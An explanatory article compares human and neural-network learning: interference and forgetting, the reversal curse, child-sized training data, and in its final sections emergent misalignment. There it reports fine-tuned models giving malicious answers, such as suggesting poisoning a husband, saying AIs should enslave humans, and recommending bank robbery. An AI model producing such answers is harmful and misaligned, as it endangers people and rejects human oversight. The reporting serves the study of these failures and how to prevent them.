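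Thirty years later, McCloskey and Cohen tried something similar with a small neural network, as French (1999) describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. The network first learned 17 sums that involved adding one, such as 4 + 1, and then trained only on 17 sums that involved adding two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15. When McCloskey and Cohen used lists of paired items, as Barnes and Underwood had, the network lost almost all of the first list before it gave any correct answers on the second. They called this catastrophic interference.

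A network can forget an old task when it learns a new one because training adjusts its weights to reduce the error on the new task. As *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* points out, nothing guarantees that the adjusted weights will still solve the old task. But shared weights also let a network apply what it learned from one case to another. French reduced the forgetting by making the network's internal patterns overlap less, but these networks generalized less well.

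A network that fails a test on old material may still retain some of what it learned. Some networks that got every old item wrong could relearn the items very quickly, though later work found cases where networks could not. Severe forgetting also occurs in animals. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They took as long to return to 40 seconds as they had taken to switch to 8, as if the first lesson had left no trace. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch between them rapidly.

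### A fast store and a slow learner

The best-known explanation of why people forget less is the theory that the hippocampus learns quickly and the neocortex slowly. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly set it out in *Why there are complementary learning systems in the hippocampus and neocortex* (1995). They trained a network on facts about plants and animals, then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. When they repeated the penguin facts by themselves, the network learned them quickly, but it began to classify other animals, and to some extent even plants, as able to swim but not fly. Mixing the penguin facts with the old ones slowed the learning but did far less damage to what the network had already learned.

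A brain made only of such a network would have to choose between learning slowly and forgetting. McClelland and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus stores a new event at once and then replays it many times, so that the neocortex can absorb it a little at a time alongside everything else. Their evidence included recordings from rats. Hippocampal cells that fired together while a rat explored a place tended to fire together again when it later slept, but had not done so when it slept before exploring. McClelland and colleagues admitted that there was little direct evidence for the next step, in which the hippocampus reactivates patterns in the neocortex.

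### Six plants on a ring

If people have this protection, interference might follow different rules in people than in simple networks. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* by giving people and networks the same two tasks.

1. In the first task, the learner sees one of six plants and marks where it grows in summer on a ring. After seeing the right answer, the learner marks where the plant grows in winter. The winter location is always the same angle from the summer one, for example 120° clockwise. Each plant appears ten times in each season.
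2. Six new plants then replace the old ones without any announcement. For one group of learners the angle stays the same, for a second group it shifts by 30°, and for a third it shifts by 180°.
3. The original plants return. Learners still see the right answers for summer but no longer for winter, so their winter answers show which rule they are using.

The study tested 305 people online, in two separate samples that gave the same main results. Each person had a matching network that trained on the same plants in the same order, although the network went through each stage a hundred times to learn it properly.

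Holton and colleagues scored each answer as

accuracy = 1 − error / 180°,

so a perfect answer scores 1, the opposite side of the ring scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5. They measured transfer, meaning how much the first task helped with the second, by how far winter accuracy changed when the new plants appeared. Compared with the 180° group, people did better by about 0.24 if the rule stayed the same and by about 0.18 if it shifted by 30°. The corresponding differences for the networks were 0.94 and 0.80. They were so large because a network that keeps using the old rule after a 180° shift lands on the exact opposite side of the ring, while people's answers were widely scattered.

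On the retest, the groups that had benefited from similarity showed more interference from the second rule. Holton and colleagues estimated the probability that a learner applied the second rule to the first set of plants, leaving out 28 people who had never learned the second rule. In people, this probability was about 0.2 higher after a 30° shift than after a 180° shift. The difference was larger in the networks, which used the new rule on the old plants after a 30° shift and went back to the old rule without any interference after a 180° shift. Holton and colleagues compare this with learning languages. Someone who knows French will learn Italian faster than someone who knows Korean, but may start putting Italian words into their French.

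People and networks therefore showed the same pattern, but it was several times stronger in the networks.

### Why similar rules do more damage

Each network had one input for every plant, a middle layer of 50 units, and four outputs that gave the summer and winter locations as coordinates. The activity a plant produced across the 50 units can be treated as a point in a 50-dimensional space. After training, the points for each set of plants lay close to a plane. Holton and colleagues measured the angle between the planes for the two sets. It was 0° when the rule stayed the same or shifted by 30°, so the network used one plane for both sets. When the rule shifted by 180°, the angle was 90°, so the two sets had separate planes.

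A short calculation shows why this matters. Because each plant has its own input, training on a new plant *b* does not change the weights that lead from an old plant *a* to the middle layer. The damage comes through the weights from the middle layer to the outputs, which all the plants share. If **h**ₐ and **h**_b are the two plants' patterns in the middle layer, **e** is the output for *b* minus the correct answer, and η is the step size, one step of training on *b* changes the output for *a* by

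−η (**h**ₐ · **h**_b) **e**.

If the two patterns are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the answer for the old plant does not change. The answer for the old plant changes by the same amount as the answer for the new one if the patterns are identical.

The correct answers help explain why the network built a second plane only for the opposed rule. For two plants with the same summer location and rules that differ by an angle δ, the cosine similarity of the correct outputs is (1 + cos δ) / 2. This is 1 for identical rules, 0.93 for a shift of 30° and 0 for a shift of 180°. A network can adapt what it already has to fit an answer that is 93% aligned with the old one, but it needs something new to produce an answer at right angles to everything it has learned. Consistent with this, the error on the second task stayed level for a while before it fell, as it had on the first task.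 A shift of 180° is therefore a special case in this task as well as a bigger change, and an ordinary pair of very different tasks may not separate so cleanly.

Holton and colleagues did not record brain activity, so they treat separate planes in people as a prediction. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (Menghi, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) provides some related evidence. In this study, 54 people learned two tasks about whether a seed would grow, one based on symbols for sun and water and the other on where the seed was planted. People whose two tasks had the same underlying structure were right 60% of the time during training, compared with 67% for people whose tasks had different structures. Menghi and colleagues had expected the opposite. Magnetic recordings showed that the brain responded to the two tasks in similar ways when they shared a structure, and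 that these responses became less similar with practice as the gap in performance narrowed. This fits the idea that the brain has to separate similar tasks. But the two tasks were mixed together throughout, so the experiment shows people confusing them during learning, not forgetting an old task after learning a new one.

### Lumpers and splitters

People in the 30° group differed sharply, which the group's average doesn't show. Of the 80 who learned the second rule, 38 (47.5%) mostly applied it to the original plants, and the other 42 mostly went back to the first rule. Holton and colleagues call the 38 lumpers and the 42 splitters, after Charles Darwin's names for naturalists who merged species and those who divided them.

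They produced a similar division in networks by changing the size of their initial random weights. Networks that start with very small weights develop patterns that follow the structure of the task. Researchers call this rich learning. In networks that start with large weights, every plant has a distinct random pattern from the beginning, and the networks mostly learn to use these patterns. Researchers call this lazy learning. On the retest, rich networks used the second rule with a probability of 1.0 and lazy networks with a probability of 0.20.

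| Measure, after a 30° shift | Lumpers | Rich networks | Splitters | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in winter accuracy when the new plants appeared | −0.06 | −0.17 | −0.21 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy on a plant whose winter location they never saw | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on summer locations in the first task | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Correctly recalled which half of the session a plant came from | 75.5% | – | 90.2% | – |
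| Angle between the planes for the two sets | – | 0.5° | – | 75° |

Lumpers adapted faster to the new plants and were better at working out a winter location they had never seen. Splitters were better at remembering summer locations, which follow no rule and have to be learned one by one. Because each group had its own advantage, it is unlikely that either was simply trying harder. Splitters were also better at remembering where or when they had learned something (source memory).

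The networks match people in the direction of every difference that Holton and colleagues could test in both, but some of the scores differ. Lazy networks scored 0.59 on the plant with the missing winter location, not far above guessing, while splitters scored 0.69 and must have learned something about the rule. No known feature of the brain corresponds to the size of a network's initial weights. Holton and colleagues also tried networks that replayed old examples, protected important weights or used separate modules, and none of these behaved like splitters.

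The scale of the experiment limits what we can conclude from it about memory outside the laboratory. People took about 35 minutes on average, which left no time for sleep or slow replay. Nobody knows whether a lumper on this task would be a lumper on another. The networks were also tiny and linear, so their outputs were weighted sums of their inputs. The main effects also appeared in small nonlinear networks, but Holton and colleagues leave tests in the deep networks used in modern AI to future work.

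Even so, the study weakens the common claim that people keep what they learn while networks overwrite it. Nearly half of the people who faced two similar rules overwrote the first within an hour, and this group generalized best.

### Blocks or a mixture

People and networks differ more clearly in how the order of study affects them. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, reanalysed an experiment in which people learned which trees would grow in two gardens. Whether a tree grew depended on how leafy it was in the north garden and on how many branches it had in the south garden. People saw a picture of the garden before each tree. Some trained on one garden at a time, while others switched between the two at random. The first group did better in a final test that mixed the gardens.

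A standard network did the opposite on a simplified version of the task. It learned both rules perfectly when training was mixed, but after blocked training it treated the first garden as if it were the second. To make a network behave more like a person, Flesch and colleagues gave it "sluggish" units that carried over some of the garden cue from earlier trials, which mixed up the cues when the gardens switched often. They also added a step that strengthened the connections between each garden's cue and the units useful for that garden, which kept the two rules separate during blocked training. *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* reports a similar benefit for people who read 200 short stories, each set in one of two cafés, and had to predict what would happen next.

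But people don't always learn better in blocks. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) discusses an earlier study in which people sorted shapes into two categories. Blocks helped when a simple rule, such as whether a line was short or long, separated the categories. Mixing helped when people had to combine length and angle in a way that is hard to put into words. Both effects were moderate, at about half a standard deviation for blocks and a third for mixing.

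Many psychologists explain such results with two separate systems, one for rules and one for gradual habits. Russin and colleagues reproduced both effects in a single transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. When it could learn only by changing its weights, mixed training worked better on both kinds of category. They then trained it on many different sorting tasks until it could pick up a new one from examples in its context. Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) compares this to a person who has learned a hundred board games and can pick up the next one quickly. The trained network could usually find a simple rule from its context, and did so better when the examples came in blocks. It had trouble finding more complicated rules this way, so it learned them by changing its weights instead, and mixing helped again.

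The benefit of blocks was partly built in, because the practice tasks had simple rules and came in blocks. Two ordinary language models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are therefore better evidence. In the manuscript version of *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2025), Russin and colleagues describe a task in which an animal's colour gives one coordinate on a grid and its species gives the other. After seeing nine of the 25 combinations, 47 of 58 people (81%) could work out the rest if the examples came in blocks, compared with 36 of 60 (60%) if they were mixed. Both language models could do this too, and did better with blocks. Russin and colleagues suggest that blocks may help the models because human writing tends to keep related things together.

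So networks need to study the two rules mixed together when they learn by changing their weights, but not when they learn in context. Learning in context leaves the weights unchanged, so studying the second rule can't overwrite the first.

The order of training examples still affects people and neural networks differently in at least one way. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave 530 people and several small transformers a task that they could solve either by memorizing answers or by finding a rule. Seeing varied examples early in training helped the people but not the transformers.

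### Learning in context means learning less in the weights

The same task also shows what pushes a learner to memorise answers or use rules. Seven pictures and seven numbers appeared in a ring, and the learner had to give the number that went with one of the pictures. The answer was always three steps clockwise from that picture, but a picture that came up often also kept the same number, so learners could memorise it instead.

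When all pictures were equally common, people found the rule. They scored 86% on new pictures but 7%, no better than chance, when they had to answer from memory. When a few pictures made up most of the training, people scored 97% from memory and 17% on new pictures. The transformers showed the same reversal at about the same degree of repetition. Very few people or transformers learned both methods until Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield gave them a deliberate mixture of repeated and varied examples.

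Russin and colleagues explain why success in context can reduce learning in the weights. Training changes weights in response to errors, so a model that already gets the answer from its context has little left to correct. With the usual loss, −ln *p*, the push on the score of the correct token is proportional to

1 − *p*.

If the context lets the model give the correct token a probability of 0.99, the push is 0.01. Without that context, the probability might be 0.20 and the push 0.80, 80 times as strong.

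To test the effect on memory, Russin and colleagues randomly prevented their network from using some of the examples in its context. The more examples they blocked, the more slowly the network learned and the more mistakes it made, but the better it remembered the answers once the context was gone. People show a similar trade-off. Those with only a few things to learn at once can hold them in working memory and learn fast, but they later remember less than people who had to learn more at once. Brain recordings also show weaker error signals when the task is easy to hold in mind.

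This likeness is more specific than a general comparison of context with working memory, because it predicts when a learner will forget. It applies only while the weights are changing, so making more mistakes in a conversation will not help a chatbot with fixed weights remember it better.

### Interference in large language models

Fine-tuning often trains a model on new material without the old, which can cause catastrophic interference. Mistral, for example, forgot old stories as Spens and Burgess fine-tuned it on new ones. The penguin experiment suggests that mixing in other material can reduce this forgetting, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues did this when they trained models on invented events. Holton and colleagues cite methods, including one for language models, that reduce forgetting by keeping new learning at right angles to old learning.

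Pretraining may offer some protection too. French describes experiments in which a network first trained on a random sample of a very regular subject. It could then learn more of that subject without catastrophic interference, because the new items were much like what it had already learned. Language models are trained on far more data than those networks were. But Holton's results suggest an exception for new material that closely resembles the old and requires a different answer, such as a tax rule that has changed slightly since last year.

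Similar facts may also interfere with each other in a model's weights without any fine-tuning. Barman and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B, the small model from their word-list tests, more than 14,000 factual questions. It correctly answered every question with fewer than 50 close neighbours in meaning, but only 26% of those with 50 to 200 and 11% of those with more than 1,000. The comparison is observational and each group contains different questions, so something else may explain part of the drop. For example, questions with many neighbours might be about people and places that rarely appear in the training text.

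They also tested competition within the context, by adding more and more similar items to what the same model had to search through. They report that it was nearly perfect with fewer than 100 competing items and failed almost completely with 200 or more, and they contrast this sudden collapse with gradual forgetting. The curve they fitted to the results is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(0.03(*n* − 120))),

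where *n* is the number of competing items. It gives 89% for 50 items, 65% for 100 and 8% for 200, which is a steep decline but hardly a cliff. The limit of about 120 is also unlikely to hold for language models in general. GPT-4.1 still recognized the pairs it had read in Cao and colleagues' much longer list, despite its many false acceptances.

Sometimes the context contradicts what is stored in the weights. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield created this conflict by showing a familiar picture in a position where the rule gave a different number from the one the learner had seen before. People and transformers trained on varied pictures followed the rule, while those trained on a few repeated pictures tended to give the old number. If language models behave the same way, corrections in the context will work least reliably for the facts a model has seen most often.

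In Holton's experiment, lumpers and splitters both learned the second rule, and only the third stage, a retest on the first rule, showed which of them had lost that rule. A model fine-tuned on this year's tax rules may likewise answer every question about them correctly but have lost last year's, so its developer has to test it on both.

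## Reversed facts: what is and is not inferred from a training text

A fine-tuned model can also fail on a fact it has just learned if the question reverses the order in which the training text stated it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed this by fine-tuning GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on sentences about fictional people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'".

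Thirty of the facts always had the name first, thirty always had the description first, and another thirty appeared in both orders so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed. Each fact came in 30 different wordings, and the tests used new ones. If the description had come first in training, the model named the right person from it 96.7% of the time. If the name had come first, the model gave the right description 50% of the time, partly because a description is harder to match exactly. When the tests reversed the training order, it scored 0.1% or less. Given Barrington's film, GPT-3 was no more likely to produce her name than a random one, and the smaller versions of GPT-3 failed in the same way.

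Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about 1,000 real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. These results are weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text put the parents first, and many film fans would also fail to identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

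*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects that sentences in ordinary language are rarely reversible. For example, "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" does not mean the same as "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness". This is a good reason not to call every failure to infer a reversed statement an error of logic. But only one person directed the invented film, so the question about its director has one right answer, which the training sentence gives.

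### Why one direction does not bring the other

If we treat the name A and the description B as one token each and ignore the words between them, the loss for the sentence "A is B" is

L = −ln P(A) − ln P(B | A).

The reversed question depends on P(A | B), the probability of the name given the description, which does not appear in this formula. In probability theory the two are connected by Bayes' rule,

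P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B),

so someone who knew the three numbers on the right could calculate the one on the left. A language model does no such calculation. When a prompt starts with the description, the model runs the description through its weights, and training on "A is B" has done nothing to make the result agree with Bayes' rule. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a very simple model whose knowledge sits in a grid of weights. Training on forward facts fills one block of the grid and leaves the block for reversed facts at zero.

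If this explanation is right, a model should do better when training sometimes makes it predict the name from the description. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this with masked training, which hides some words in a sentence and has the model fill them in from the words on both sides. They trained their models on most facts in both directions but on the test facts in only one.

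| Facts | Next-token training | Masked training | Masked training that never hides the answer to the reversed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations among 1,000 invented things | Near 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense creatures | Near 0% | 60.2% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 0% |

In the last two rows, the masked model was also a different, smaller model, so its results are not exactly comparable with the next-token model's. The final column is better evidence for the mechanism because the only difference there is which words are hidden during training.

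Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that even the successful models probably learned a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. The models' internal activity for a fact was very different from their activity for its reverse, and in one type of model, a simple classifier could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. A more complicated link could have escaped their test. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) describes a different design that learns representations of whole concepts. It can reverse some facts without training on the reversed versions, but has more trouble as the network gets deeper.

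Developers can also change the training text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the order reversed but names kept intact. The models did far better on reversed questions. They argue that more web text alone will not solve the problem, because most facts are rare and may never appear in the other order. Diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right, have a weaker form of the problem, though *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that they still have it.

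### Stored facts that a question does not reach

Large commercial models now handle most reversed questions about real facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the article up to where the fact appears. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts.

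The researchers then removed the article and asked four questions about each fact, two in each direction. When the same models could not reason before answering, they failed at least one question for 26% to 34% of the facts. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the article's order and 74% when the question reversed that order. Letting the model reason first cut this gap from nine percentage points to two. In a multiple-choice test, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones.

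Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. That may be true of these facts, but the web probably states many of them in both orders, so the models may not have reversed anything. The sentences about Daphne Barrington are a stricter test. Rare facts were also harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63.3% of those from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited.

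### The same facts in the weights and in the context

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the invented celebrities. They either fine-tuned the model on the sentences or put all of the sentences into its context, then had it choose which of four names matched a description. With the sentences in context, it was right almost every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, although guessing would have given 25%. It had learned to favor names that came after descriptions in training, whoever the question was about. A score near zero can therefore reflect a learned bias as well as a missing fact.

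Fine-tuning did better when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues took real facts about animals and objects and replaced the words with nonsense so that the model could not already know the facts. The fine-tuned model reversed some of them correctly. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to work out that an eagle is a bird.

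The researchers also gave a model the sentences in context and had it write out what followed from them, including the reversals. Fine-tuning on both the original sentences and these additions brought the score on the celebrities close to the score with everything in context. A student does something similar when she turns her notes into flashcards with questions on both sides.

This requires somebody to guess in advance which questions will come up. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) propose looking up the original text when the question arrives. They start from experiments in which rats explored a maze containing food and water when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. The rats ignored both, but when they were later hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place. Psychologists call this latent learning because the animal learns something before it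 has any use for it.

To see whether a language model could do the same, the researchers trained a small transformer on 20,000 invented facts and on the reversals of all but 200 of them. The model could recall those 200 facts forwards, and it could reverse a fact that was in its context. But it got almost none of the 200 reversals right when it had to rely on its weights. When a program put the relevant training sentence into the context, along with a few irrelevant ones, the model did very well on the reversals.

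Retrieval helped much less if the model had not learned to use the retrieved text. Some training documents contained a fact and its reversal side by side, and without these documents, the model with retrieval correctly answered only about 12% of the reversed questions.

In a second test, the model learned thousands of codes, each replacing 40 symbols with others. It could recite a complete code, but when a message required entries it had never practised using, it could encode the message only if the code was in its context. A student who can recite a grammar table but can't use it in a sentence has the same problem.

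Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus brings back a particular experience so that an animal can use it in a new way, just as their program fetched sentences for the model. The evidence from animals is mixed, since damage to the hippocampus impairs latent learning in some experiments but not in others. The researchers also specified which sentence the program should fetch, an advantage no brain has. They acknowledge that finding the right memory is hard and that people often fail at it too.

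### How well people recall in both directions

Psychologists test recall in both directions by having people study pairs of words, then giving them one word from each pair and asking for the other. Kahana's *Associative symmetry and memory theory* reviewed these experiments and found that the great majority showed no significant difference between recalling the second word from the first and the first from the second. Caplan et al. (2006) report that someone's success in one direction predicts success in the other almost as well as it predicts success on a repeat of the same test. This suggests that people store the pair as a unit, which Coda-Forno and colleagues did not find in their models.

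Many experiments that seem to show that people can infer reversed pairs accidentally trained both directions or showed both items at once. Navarro and Wasserman (2025) avoided both flaws in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, and people still learned the reversed pairs. In one experiment, they left a one-second gap between the items.

Longer sequences are an exception, because people recall them better forwards than backwards. Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, found this when people learned three words or a whole list, and most people can't say the alphabet backwards without effort. Pairs of words that already belong together may be another exception. The Psychonomic Society's *Why we don't serve "cheese and macaroni"* describes research suggesting that people keep separate forward and backward links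 for such words, and can strengthen one more than the other.

People also have asymmetric memories, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as extreme as a drop in accuracy from 96.7% to 0.1%. Part of the difference may come from how people study. Someone who learns a pair of words can hold both in mind and rehearse them in either order, whereas next-token training only trains a model to predict the later word from the earlier one. Learning the alphabet is more like next-token training, since nearly everyone practises it in one direction.

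Calderon and colleagues compare a stored fact that a model can't produce to a name on the tip of one's tongue. The comparison describes behaviour reasonably well, since people and models can both recognize an answer they could not recall and may find it after more thought, but it does not show that they search for it in the same way.

### How much text a child hears

A child also learns language from far fewer words than a large model. When researchers started the BabyLM challenge in 2023, they estimated that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age twelve. The challenge asks competitors to train the best language model they can on a similar amount. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 10 million and 100 million words for the two standard tracks and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

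The Apertus models were trained on 15 trillion tokens. At about three words for every four tokens, that is roughly 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times the larger BabyLM limit. A child who heard 7 million words a year would need about 1.6 million years to hear that many.

Masked training has done well in the challenge, as it did on reversed facts. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was a masked model, with the choice of hidden words changing during training. Other strong entries combined masking with next-word prediction. One plausible reason for masking's success is that hiding different words lets a model learn several things from the same sentence, which matters more when there are few sentences.

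The organizers' report on the first round found that the best entries outscored some models trained on trillions of words. But the challenge mainly tests grammar and basic understanding of language, for example by checking whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. It doesn't test knowledge of the facts in an encyclopedia, most of which no model could learn from 100 million words.

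The training is also less childlike than the word limit suggests. Models may go through the text ten times. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the text in the first challenge was of a kind that a child might hear or read, and the rest included Wikipedia. On the other hand, a child can see what people are talking about and ask questions, while models in the standard tracks can do neither. The results therefore show that a network can learn a good deal of grammar from a child-sized amount of text, but not that it learns grammar as a child does.

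### One lifetime, or evolution as well

Some researchers think comparing a model's training data with a single childhood is unfair, because a child's brain does not start as a blank network. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that animals owe most of their abilities to evolution and comparatively little to clever learning. A foal, for example, can walk within hours of birth. On this view, training a network corresponds to both evolution and learning in animals, and Zador suggested that "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name for it as "supervised learning".

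Zador also pointed out that the genome is too small to list every connection in a human brain. It has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, so it can hold at most about 6 billion bits. He estimated that the list would take more than 10¹⁵ bits. Genes must therefore specify general rules for wiring the brain and leave out most of the details.

This limit also counts against treating pretraining as evolution alone. Six billion bits is about a fifth of what a model with 8 billion weights could store at 3.6 bits per weight, and the genome also has to hold instructions for the rest of the body. It has no room for a vocabulary or an encyclopedia, and English is far too recent for evolution to have put its words there. Children have to learn these things during their lives, as models learn them in pretraining.

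In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy called pretraining a "crappy evolution", but said that it both fills the model with knowledge and builds the general machinery that lets it learn from its context. Evolution plus childhood is the fairer comparison for building that machinery, while a single lifetime is fairer for learning a particular fact, such as who directed a film, because nobody inherits such facts.

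The BabyLM results weaken the claim that a learner needs a great deal of innate knowledge of grammar, since the competitors' networks can start from random weights. But they don't show that a learner needs no innate structure. The researchers chose each network's design and training method, often after many failed attempts, and those choices gave the networks some of the structure that evolution gave children.

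Neither side of this dispute explains GPT-3's failure on Daphne Barrington. The model was already pretrained when it was trained on the fact about her, so it had whatever advantage pretraining gives, and the training text stated that fact in 30 wordings.

### From "the model has read it" to "the model knows it"

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on leaflets that each name a drug and then list its side effects. After enough training on several wordings of each leaflet, the model can probably list a drug's side effects when given its name. But the hospital can't assume that the model will also name the drug when a doctor describes a patient's rash.

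The form of the question can matter as well as the direction. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two models on the same new facts, all written as plain statements. Both completed the statements almost equally well, but one was much better at other forms of request because its earlier training had included five such forms with different facts. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in their 13 models, perhaps because those models' training had already included most ways of asking a question.

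A text's presence in the training data is even weaker evidence that a model learned its contents. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on *Sandman Slim* but could reproduce almost none of it. However, a model that answers wrongly may still have stored the fact. When models built to reason before answering did so, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they had failed to recall directly. Models can also learn things a text does not state, since narrow training can sometimes change their behaviour on unrelated subjects.

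Relying on a model to reverse a fact is safest when the text is in its context, where even GPT-4 could do it. The hospital could therefore keep the leaflets in a searchable file and give the model the relevant ones with each question. A keyword search for "rash" finds the right leaflet whether the word comes before or after the drug's name.

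## Insecure code: narrow training that changes general behaviour

Training examples can change a model's behaviour on subjects they don't cover. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each followed by code with a security flaw that a hacker could use. The examples didn't point out the flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), it also began to give malicious answers on other subjects. In response to a message about being fed up with a husband, it suggested baking him muffins with antifreeze in them. When the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it said that AIs should enslave humans.

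Researchers call a model aligned if it acts in line with human values and intentions, so Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. Most answers stayed normal, and the same question could get a pleasant reply one time and a malicious one the next. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, showed a weaker effect, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the researchers asked it for code.

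### The same code for a class

The most informative control used the same insecure code and changed only the user's request, which now gave a legitimate purpose for the code, such as teaching or testing a security scanner. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code (Giordani, 2025, *Re-Emergent Misalignment*). The insecure code therefore can't be the whole cause of the misalignment.

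The model also had not simply stopped refusing harmful requests. It still refused to give a recipe for napalm, and it gave malicious answers to innocent questions, such as "What's your wish?", much more often than models that Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

Giordani looked at how the two sets of examples would change a model's weights. Examples from the same set pushed the weights in similar directions, while examples from different sets pushed them in unrelated or opposed ones. The opposition may be partly a product of the method, because he first subtracted a common average from the measurements, which always leaves the two groups' own averages on opposite sides of zero. But the two sets did affect the weights differently, even though they contained the same code.

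### Bad advice and odd tastes

The effect also occurs without code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write questions and answers in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training on right answers did not. After training on bad car advice, it answered a request for ways to make money quickly with "Rob a bank". Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, where the model had no wrong answers to imitate.

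Quanta Magazine reports that other researchers trained models on bad medical, financial or sports advice and got misaligned answers 40% of the time. Harmless training examples can also cause some misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found this in *Inoculation Prompting* when they trained models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Another language model usually grades the answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that changing the grader or its threshold can substantially shift the rate for identical answers. They tested eight models on 13 training sets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate could behave badly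 in quite different ways.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in answer length explained most of the apparent recovery of misaligned models after a handful of good examples. This is a reason for caution about similar results, including the finding in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) that 120 examples of secure code brought a misaligned model's score back to zero.

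### Seeing oneself as a cheat

The result with the teaching request seems very human. A programmer who secretly leaves security holes in customers' software may come to see himself as a cheat and find the next dishonest act easier, but an instructor who writes the same code for a class has no reason to think worse of herself. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1972 that people learn about their own attitudes partly by observing what they do, and that they conclude less from an act when circumstances explain it.

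But the change is larger than it would usually be in a person. Few people who give bad advice about cars also recommend bank robbery, and liking bad recorder playing doesn't make people malicious. People can also weigh a few shameful acts against a lifetime of others. The experiments show that a model's later behaviour depends on the apparent purpose of what it learned to do, but not that the model has a view of itself. Models' descriptions of themselves are a separate kind of evidence, with its own problems.

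### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

If training on an unwanted behaviour does less damage when the prompt requests that behaviour, developers can add the request themselves. Tan and colleagues call this inoculation prompting. They include an instruction requesting the behaviour during training and remove it afterwards.

In a simple test, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish without capitals.

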